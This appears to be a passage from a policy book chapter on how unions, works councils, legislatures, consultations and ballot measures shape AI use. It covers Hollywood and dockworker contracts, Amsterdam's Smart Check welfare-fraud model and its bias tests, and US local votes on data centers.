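American law requires an employer to bargain in good faith with its employees' union over wages, hours and working conditions. Whether this duty covers AI is disputed. *A Concerted Effort to Regulate Workplace Technology* (Tuffo, 2026), written for public employers, explains that many employers see workplace technology as management's decision, while unions increasingly treat it as a core condition of employment. This dispute matters much less once both sides have signed a clause on AI.

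A contract can resolve all five questions about enforcement. It names the employers that owe the duty and the union that can complain, and its clauses can be specific because both sides know the industry. Unlike the driver in Tallinn, a union member does not have to go to court alone. The member files a grievance, which the union and employer first try to settle. If they fail, the union can usually take the case to an arbitrator, whose decision American courts rarely overturn. The union can also demand information it needs to enforce the contract, whereas a rejected job applicant in New York has no such right.

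Unions usually promise not to strike while a contract is in force, so the threat of a strike matters most when the contract is about to expire. The threat works only if the employer still needs the workers.

### The writers' contracts

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 (DLA Piper, 2023), partly over AI. The guild's summary of the resulting contract, reproduced in Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned*, includes the rule that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". AI-generated text also cannot count as source material.

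These definitions protect writers' pay and credit. Suppose a studio has a chatbot draft a story and hires a writer to turn it into a screenplay. If the chatbot's story counted as source material, as a novel does, the studio could treat the screenplay as an adaptation and give the writer a lesser credit and fewer rights. Under the contract, the writer is the original author. The studio must also disclose that the story came from AI. It cannot require the writer to use AI, but the writer may use it with the studio's consent.

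The contract does not require a studio to hire a writer at all. American copyright law gives writers some protection, because it does not cover purely machine-written text and a studio would want to own its scripts.

The 2023 contract left open whether studios could let AI companies train models on members' scripts. The guild only reserved the right to argue that this was illegal. In December 2024 it urged the studios to "come off the sidelines" and sue AI companies that had used the scripts without permission.

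Fortune (2026) reports that the next contract took only about three weeks to negotiate. It runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. Under the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026), a company must now notify the guild if it licenses scripts to train "a public-facing commercially available" generative AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any".

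The guild has a right to hear about a licensing deal and discuss it, but no right to stop it or to be paid. A studio has to give notice only if an unaffiliated company pays for the license. It does not have to give notice if it trains its own model on the scripts, although the guild can still ask about AI at meetings twice a year.

The Writers Guild of America had priorities besides AI in 2026. The guild's summary describes the health fund as a key focus of the talks, and the companies agreed to about $280 million in new contributions to it. A union has limited bargaining power, so the more it uses to win limits on AI, the less it has left for health insurance.

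### Digital replicas and synthetic actors

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023. Its contract, the *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), ran until June 2026. It distinguished digital replicas, which imitate a particular performer, from synthetic performers, which look human but do not resemble anyone identifiable.

A producer needed consent based on a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" to create a replica with a performer's participation. If the producer then used the replica to act in the same film, the performer was paid for the days the work would have taken in person. For synthetic performers, the producer only had to notify the union and bargain.

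Outside film and television, SAG-AFTRA's video game performers struck for more than ten months in 2024 and 2025, largely over AI. In May 2025 the union filed a labor charge against a subsidiary of Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, for using an AI version of Darth Vader's voice without notice or bargaining. The family of the late James Earl Jones, who originally voiced the character, had agreed to the use, but their consent could not settle the complaint, which was about other actors who might have done the work.

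In 2025, publicity for Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", alarmed many performers. The four-year 2026 contract addresses both replicas and synthetic performers. The Association of Talent Agents describes the changes in its *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as a scanned replica |
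| Replica that the producer did not create | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the day performer rate, plus any residuals (payments for reuse) |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replicas during a strike | No explicit ban | Banned if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
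| Licensing performances to train public AI systems | No specific duty to notify the union | Notice and talks, as for writers |

The new contract also closes a loophole. Producers could already use a replica to alter a performance without fresh consent if the change stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded", so a producer could have rewritten a scene after filming and argued that the new version was scripted. Now a script counts only if the performer had received it by the last day of filming that scene.

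The ban on replicas during strikes protects the union's main source of power. But strikes usually begin after a contract expires, so the union may have to rely on general labor law to keep the ban in force.

The union had been expected to seek a fee for synthetic performers equal to what a human would have earned, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this unacceptable because the studios had not yet used synthetic performers. Instead, the producers stated that they do not intend to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica. They must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If they break these commitments, the union can seek damages in arbitration that are not limited to the wages a human would have earned.

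That last term could make the rule a much stronger deterrent. Suppose an actor would cost $60,000 and a synthetic performer $10,000. If damages could not exceed the actor's pay, a producer would still profit on average from breaking the rule unless the chance of losing the arbitration was above 83 percent. With damages of $200,000, the threshold falls to 25 percent. Delay is a further deterrent, because Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, which is awkward for a production that has already booked its stages.

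The contract does not define "significant additional value". A producer could plausibly claim it for a stunt that no human could survive, but also for a character who never ages over ten seasons. Union leaders expect synthetic performers to stay limited to a few unusual cases, according to RedShark News, but that depends on how the first arbitrators interpret the phrase. The union's 2025 contract for commercials is more predictable because, SAG-AFTRA reports, it removes the cost advantage of synthetic performers.

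Members seem satisfied. They approved the 2026 contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, according to Screen Daily, compared with 78 percent in 2023.

### What the dockworkers banned

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents about 45,000 container workers on the East and Gulf coasts. The Hill's *Automation takes center stage in port negotiations* reports that during the 2024 talks the union's president, Harold Daggett, demanded "airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation". Union members struck for three days that October. FreightWaves' *ILA breaks off East Coast port contract talks* reports that the talks then broke off again over semi-automated equipment. The two sides later agreed on a contract that runs until September 2030.

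The text, published by the employers' group USMX, is much stricter than Hollywood's:

- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment.
- They may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.
- They may not use automation or AI for clerical work, such as checking containers in and out.
- Newly installed yard cranes may be remote-controlled, but each needs its own operator when ships and trucks are being served at the same time.

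The first ban is weaker than it looks, because "fully-automated" means "devoid of human interaction". An employer could argue that one person pressing a button counts as human interaction, much as the bank could point to its clerk. The clerical ban and the minimum staffing requirement are harder to evade. Union clerks must visually check each truck's details as it passes the gate, "not from a recording".

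The union can delay other new technology and bargain over it, but has no final veto. An employer must announce its plan, including the staffing and the new work it will create. The local parties have 120 days to agree, a national committee gets another 30, and any remaining issues go to binding arbitration. The whole process can take up to about seven months, plus the hearing. Daggett did not get the airtight language he wanted, though Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the union won guaranteed jobs where employers introduce partial automation.

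The enforcement terms are stronger than those in most of the statutes. Some union clerks have read-only access to the terminal's software, so they can see who entered or changed a record. If they find signs that software has taken over clerical work, the union can demand an audit by an auditor both sides choose. A terminal that has broken the technology rules pays $10,000 a day, nearly seven times New York City's highest daily fine for an unaudited hiring tool. The money goes to a local fund that supplements dockworkers' wages, while the drivers Uber blocked receive nothing from its fine. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor.

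The West Coast dockworkers' contract, by contrast, forbids the union from interfering with employers' right to use "labor-saving devices", according to a passage quoted by the employers' association, PMA. The union has won large pay increases, but Californian ports have introduced driverless vehicles that eliminated hundreds of jobs, according to Fortune (2024).

### Germany's works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council is legally separate from the unions and may not call a strike. It relies instead on co-determination, which means the employer cannot act on certain subjects without its agreement.

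One of those subjects, listed in section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, is technical equipment "designed" to monitor employees' behavior or performance. Germany's Federal Labor Court reads this to include any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most workplace software qualifies because it records who did what. A German hospital that wanted to score call handlers' empathy would need an agreement with its works council first. The council could insist that managers never use the scores for discipline, or that call handlers can have a score corrected. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. If the hospital starts without an agreement or a board decision, a court can order it to stop.

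The council also needs to understand the software. Normally it must show that it needs an outside expert before the employer has to pay for one, but since 2021 the law has presumed that need whenever the council has to assess AI. The two sides must still agree on the expert and the fee, so an employer can slow the process.

A case in Hamburg shows a limit of co-determination. A company let its employees use ChatGPT through a web browser and issued guidelines, including a duty to label work done with AI. Employees had to open their own accounts and pay any costs. The group's works council asked the labor court to stop this, and in January 2024 the court refused. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the employer could not see those records, so it could not use them to monitor anyone. The court also treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which are not subject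 to co-determination.

German law gives employees a stronger position against being monitored by AI than against being replaced by it. The ruling makes sense for a right about surveillance, but it means that a chatbot that gradually takes over a translator's work may not be subject to co-determination if the employer receives no usage data, although a time clock is. The employer must still inform the council about planned uses of AI and discuss them, and large job cuts trigger other rights.

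### California's vetoed notice bill

California's AB 2656 would have given public-sector unions much less than co-determination. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2656* (2026), a public employer would have had to give a union 45 days' written notice before developing, buying or requiring the use of generative AI for work that the union's members do. An association of police officers sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2656 (Petrie-Norris)* (2026). If a city wanted software to draft police reports from body-camera recordings, for example, the officers' union would have had 45 days to ask who would be held responsible if the software invented a detail.

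The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly gave its final approval 74 to 2. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, the day he signed SB 947.

Lawyers for public employers had called the notice redundant. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* points out that cities and counties must already notify unions and negotiate when a change affects employees' duties or workload. But it says only that existing law "arguably" requires notice, and concedes that there may be no precedent on AI. A fixed 45-day period would have settled that uncertainty with little burden on employers, since the bill gave unions no power to block a purchase.

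Newsom had accepted a similar rule a year earlier. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 339* (2025) requires local agencies to give unions 45 days' notice before seeking contractors for work that union members do. A city must therefore notify its clerks' union before inviting outside firms to bid on processing permits, but it has no equally clear duty if its own staff build an AI tool for the same job.

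### People without a seat at the table

Most American workers have no union. In 2025 unions represented about 11 percent of employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. About a third of public employees were members, compared with about 6 percent in the private sector. SB 947's waiver for union contracts is useful only to workers who have a union. Coverage is much higher in some countries and averages about a third across the OECD. Fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces in Germany have a works council, but those that do tend to be large, so councils represent more than a third of private-sector employees.

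Contracts also bind only the employers that sign them. A start-up that makes films entirely with AI has no obligations to SAG-AFTRA, and if its films are cheap and popular, the studios will have a reason to demand weaker terms in 2030. Four years is also a long time for an AI clause to run, given how much scores on the Remote Labor Index rose in just over a year.

Future workers have no vote on these contracts. A union could protect every current member while letting the employer stop hiring, and members near retirement might prefer higher pay to jobs for the next generation. Consumers have no vote either, although their interests sometimes match the union's. The Communications Workers of America sponsored a 2026 California law that requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions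 (2026). Customers disputing a bill may welcome that as much as call center staff do. But nobody in contract negotiations represents shoppers who would rather have lower shipping costs than more dockworkers, which is one argument for deciding some questions by public vote.

### The cost to productivity

Economists mainly object that these terms discourage investment through what they call hold-up. Suppose a crane costs $10 million and would save $12 million over its life. If the union can insist on staffing that uses up half of the savings, the employer gets back only $6 million and does not buy the crane. The employer and the union lose a $2 million gain they could have shared.

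Research partly supports this objection. In a 2004 review of American studies, the economist Barry Hirsch found that unionized companies tend to invest less, but that unions' average effect on productivity is close to zero. For Germany and other European countries, Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer concluded in 2022 that co-determination has had zero or small positive effects on both companies and workers. Neither finding is about modern AI, which may offer much larger savings than the machines in these studies.

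Dockworkers reply that automation often fails to deliver what its sellers promise. A 2018 McKinsey study found that automated ports had lower operating costs but were 7 to 15 percent less productive than conventional ones. The ILA's contract also lets ports expand with new yard cranes, and commits both sides to technology that helps an operator stack containers faster, which is close to what Brynjolfsson calls augmentation. The ban on AI for clerical work is harder to defend on these grounds, because it applies even if software would make fewer mistakes than a clerk.

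Evidence on jobs comes mainly from the two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. A 2022 study for the West Coast union estimated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs there. A study for the employers the same year found that paid hours at those terminals had risen by 31.5 percent since 2015, compared with 13.9 percent at other terminals. Both findings could be true, because a terminal that attracts more cargo can employ more people while needing fewer per container.

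It is too early to separate the effect of Hollywood's AI terms from that of other changes in the industry. The writers' guild attributes part of its health fund's trouble to an industry contraction that has reduced the number of jobs. If fewer writers are working in 2030, studios can blame weak demand, and the guild will struggle to prove that AI was the cause.

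## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the American votes on data centers

Unions and works councils represent an employer's staff, so people who apply for welfare or live next to a data center need another way to influence AI. The Council of Europe's parliamentarians have called for democratic oversight throughout an AI system's life. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about a model for checking benefit applications, tested it on real applicants and dropped it in November 2023. Three years later, residents of dozens of American communities voted on data centers. Many of those votes bound local officials but covered only what companies may build, while the recipients in Amsterdam gave non-binding advice about the software itself.

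### The childcare benefits scandal

Until 2020, the Dutch national benefits office used a risk model to pick out childcare and rent benefit claims for manual checks. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch law article, explains that the model could select people by characteristics such as nationality. The officials who checked the claims knew that a claim had a high score but not why. Some later said they might have searched extra carefully for evidence that confirmed the score. Human review may therefore have increased the suspicion that a high score created.

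The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, and most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, carried by the Pulitzer Center. The model, harsh rules and heavy paperwork demands all contributed to the scandal. Çapkurt reports that nobody can now reconstruct how the model's scores affected individual parents.

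Amsterdam started designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to avoid those mistakes. Caseworkers already sent suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, and that the city aimed to keep people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

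### How Smart Check scored applicants

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff could see what had raised a score. Smart Check marked an application for investigation if the score exceeded 0.56.

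According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a marked application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The first employee had a checklist of six questions to discourage blind trust in the score. Applicants could opt out of the scoring, but nobody did. Çapkurt concludes that Smart Check was probably not a "solely" automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because staff had real discretion. Article 22, which cost Uber €825 million, would therefore probably not have stopped Amsterdam from using the model.

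The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in those data. Staff had judged which cases deserved investigation, so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such data tends to flag too many people.

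### Measuring and correcting the bias

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of earlier applications. Experts reexamined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common fairness measures for this first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
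| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in the data deserved investigation, against 47 percent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot be fair by all four measures at once. The difference may be partly an artifact, because it depends on what city staff considered suspicious.

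Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

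To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 cases from non-Western applicants contained serious errors. If each of those counts as 0.8 of a case and each of the other 40 counts as 1.3, the totals become 48 and 52. The model is then trained as though 48 percent of the group's cases contained serious errors, so it estimates a lower risk for the group. The city did the reverse for Western applicants.

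This nearly eliminated the gap the city was trying to close. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and it made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not included in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of this kind of problem, arguing that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighborhoods.

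### The recipients' objections

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. Its members still opposed the experiment, and in March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They called it disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

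The later pilot gives that argument some support. At a fraud rate of three percent, about 47 of its 1,582 applications would be fraudulent. Smart Check flagged 408, so even if it had caught every fraud, 361 of the flagged applicants, or 88 percent, would not have committed any. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common and can also leave people in debt. But either can lead to a home visit from an investigator, which is a heavy response to a mistake on a form.

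Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members feared another scandal. They had good reason to fear one, and their suspicion that the model might discriminate was at least as accurate as the city's optimism. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the investigators that welfare recipients had always thought the caseworkers discriminated too.

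The city went ahead without the recipients' consent. After years of work, it informed the elected city council in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

### What the live pilot found

Smart Check scored real applications for several months in the spring and summer of 2023 and flagged 26 percent of them. This led to more investigations, although the city had hoped for fewer. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications, a problem that would have been easy to fix.

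The bias was harder to fix because it had changed direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. The correction had worked on old applications but not on new ones.

Accounts differ on whether the model was better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Pulitzer Center says it did no better than a caseworker. According to Çapkurt, the city told its council that the model had selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Neither claim is very reliable, because Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced manual screening during the pilot. To compare the model with caseworkers properly, the city would have needed caseworkers to screen the same applications without seeing the model's scores.

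The pilot may also have been too small to measure bias. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A gap of 22 percent would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 men. If the model treated both sexes identically, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in eight. On these assumptions, three or four times as many applications would probably have been enough to distinguish bias from chance. De Koning's team wanted another 12 months, which might have provided that many.

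Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte had reviewed the model and had also built the model involved in the childcare scandal.

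### Whether the caseworkers were any fairer

Some of the people who built Smart Check thought the city had chosen the worse option. In the city's analysis before the pilot, the model had treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, pointed out that stopping the pilot was also a decision to go back to a biased manual process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents.

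This is a serious objection, because in the pilot the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the caseworkers had the same tendency. Ending the project probably did little for either group, though it spared some people an investigation. It still makes sense to be stricter with a model, because it applies one pattern to every applicant in the city, while caseworkers make different mistakes. Advocates also feared that officials would hide behind the software when someone challenged a decision. These reasons justify demanding good evidence before introducing a model, but the caseworkers' bias needs to be addressed too.

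The city has been slow to address that bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council that apparently dates from 2024, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias because every human has it. He planned to add random checks to those based on suspicion. This is sensible because investigators who visit only people who look suspicious never learn how often everyone else makes mistakes. A random sample gives an error rate for each group that does not depend on hunches. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

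### What allowed Amsterdam to stop

Amsterdam published the documents, gave journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on its own data, so outsiders could confirm the bias. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

But openness depended on the city's goodwill. In December 2023, Amnesty International (2023) complained that neither the Dutch algorithm register nor the government's human rights assessment was binding. The register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, also omits the pilot's results. It lists the model as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do.

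The pilot mattered more, because the city had agreed to judge the model on bias and accuracy and treated it as an experiment that could fail. The city does not seem to have decided in advance how large a gap would end the project, which left whether to continue open to argument. A written rule could have set the largest acceptable gap and the number of applications needed to measure it. This would have protected applicants if an alderman wanted to continue despite a larger gap, and the project if an alderman wanted to end it for fear of bad publicity.

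As alderman, Groot Wassink made the final decision. Dutch city councils appoint aldermen and can dismiss them, so he had to defend the results to the council. But the council never voted on the model. With a more stubborn alderman or a less attentive council, the same findings might have led to another round of adjustments.

The Participation Council did not last much longer than the model. The city council abolished it on January 24, 2024, because an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly, according to the decree by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The decree does not mention Smart Check, so there is no good reason to call the abolition retaliation. But it left recipients without a standing council of their own while the city prepared a replacement. The successor, which is also an advisory body, reserves at least six of its up to twelve seats for recipients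 or members of their organizations, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025).

### Forty-one votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The data center industry lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

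The measures differed in what they could require. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, limits on electricity use, zoning decisions for particular sites, agreements with developers and rules requiring voter approval for future projects. It also lists advisory questions, which officials may ignore.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. A 25-megawatt center running constantly uses about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. The largest AI data centers use many times more, so the limit excludes them but allows smaller ones. Whether a developer could build two 20-megawatt centers side by side depends on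 how each town's rule counts neighboring buildings.

Most voters seem to have been thinking mainly about local issues, rather than AI replacing people or superintelligence. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years. Voters also worried about water and about noise from cooling systems and generators. Supporters pointed to jobs, investment and property tax revenue.

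The result is lopsided, but the 41 places were not a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a project has already angered people. A broader check is an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which found 71 percent of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers. The votes are still better evidence than most polls of what people will accept, since residents faced a specific decision and could lose tax revenue by rejecting data centers.

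### Whether a local ban only moves the building

One objection to local bans is that the company can build somewhere else, since a data center for training an AI model does not need to be near the people who will use it. If a company has ten suitable sites and needs one, it can still build after nine towns reject it. The tenth town may be poorer, or in a state where residents cannot put such a question on the ballot.

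How much this matters depends on what the voters wanted. A town that objects to noise or to losing farmland gets what it voted for, even if the data center is built 50 miles away. But a ban may not protect voters who are worried about electricity bills. Utilities often spread the cost of new power plants and lines across a wide region, so residents can end up paying for a data center in the next county. A state utility commission could protect them better by making data centers pay for the equipment they need.

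Local bans are an even weaker way to control AI. Even if Piqua keeps out every data center, its employers can still screen applicants and its schools can still mark essays with software that runs in another state. A few dozen refusals may delay the industry and raise its costs, particularly if many more towns follow, but they don't force companies to test their models or have a person decide whom to dismiss. A town that rejects a data center also rejects all of its uses, including hospital records and weather forecasts.

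The American votes nevertheless had an advantage over Amsterdam's consultation, because they could be binding. When voters rejected a binding measure, the decision stood unless officials or voters later changed the rule. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council opposed the whole experiment, but the city started it a year later.

### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel, an idea taken from the jury, is a small group of people who study a question, hear experts and make recommendations. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city counts the Participation Council as such a panel and says it gave "valuable input" on Smart Check. The guidelines leave out the council's main recommendation, which was to stop Smart Check. In its official response, the city had accepted some changes to the variables and continued.

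The Participation Council was unusual for a panel because its members were welfare recipients or their representatives. They knew things the data scientists didn't, such as what it is like to have an investigator at the door. But they could not claim to represent taxpayers, who also have an interest in how the city spends welfare money. Organizers of citizens' assemblies usually draw members by lot instead, then balance the group by age, sex, education and region. That represents the public better, but an assembly of 60 people might include only one or two on welfare.

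The guidelines mention other panels on AI, including one that Belgium launched in February 2024 to help shape the future of AI in Europe. Another is in Amsterdam, where residents have worked with engineers since 2024 on software that recognizes objects in pictures of public spaces. They take part throughout research and development, so they can influence the design before the city has worked on it for years, which the Participation Council only partly managed to do. Panels take a lot of a few people's time, while surveys reach many more people in less depth. Neither gives the public any power unless officials must act on the result or at least explain publicly why they won't.

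### Measuring "strong public buy-in" for superintelligence

There are several ways to measure the public buy-in that the Pro-Human AI Declaration requires before anyone develops superintelligence, and each captures something different.

| Method | Who answers | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | About 1,000 people | Cheap and easy to repeat | Most people answer without having studied the question |
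| Citizens' assembly | Often 50 to 150 people drawn by lot | Members have time to learn and argue | Small, and usually only advisory |
| Referendum | Everyone who votes | Can bind a government | Reduces the choice to yes or no |
| Vote in parliament | Elected representatives | Can attach conditions and amend them later | Voters may have chosen them for other reasons |

An assembly is too small to measure support precisely. If 42 of 60 members approve, support among the whole population after the same deliberation could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 80 percent. The members' reasons may be more useful than the vote count. An assembly could first work out which safeguards people would insist on, a parliament could write them into a bill, and voters could then approve or reject the bill in a referendum, though this would take years.

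The wording of the question also determines how undecided people count. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 22 percent took no side on the ban. They would in effect support the ban if developers needed approval from a majority of the public, but support the developers if the ban needed the majority. Some people may also vote no on anything unfamiliar, so Redbud Consulting sorts the data center measures by what a yes vote would do. A government that wanted an honest answer would have to set the question, the majority required and the minimum turnout before the campaign began.

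It would also have to decide which public to ask. A data center's noise mostly affects people nearby, but a superintelligent system that escaped human control could endanger everyone. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American referendum would leave out nearly everyone at risk. A world referendum is not realistic, and the closest practical substitute is probably a treaty that many parliaments ratify, though it would count the consent of governments that never face a free election.

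Timing may be the hardest part. Amsterdam's council learned of Smart Check after years of work, when money and reputations already depended on it, but the city could still switch the model off. Voters in Piqua can repeal their ban. People might be unable to reverse a decision to build superintelligence, so a vote on it would have to come before development, when the public knows least about what it is approving.
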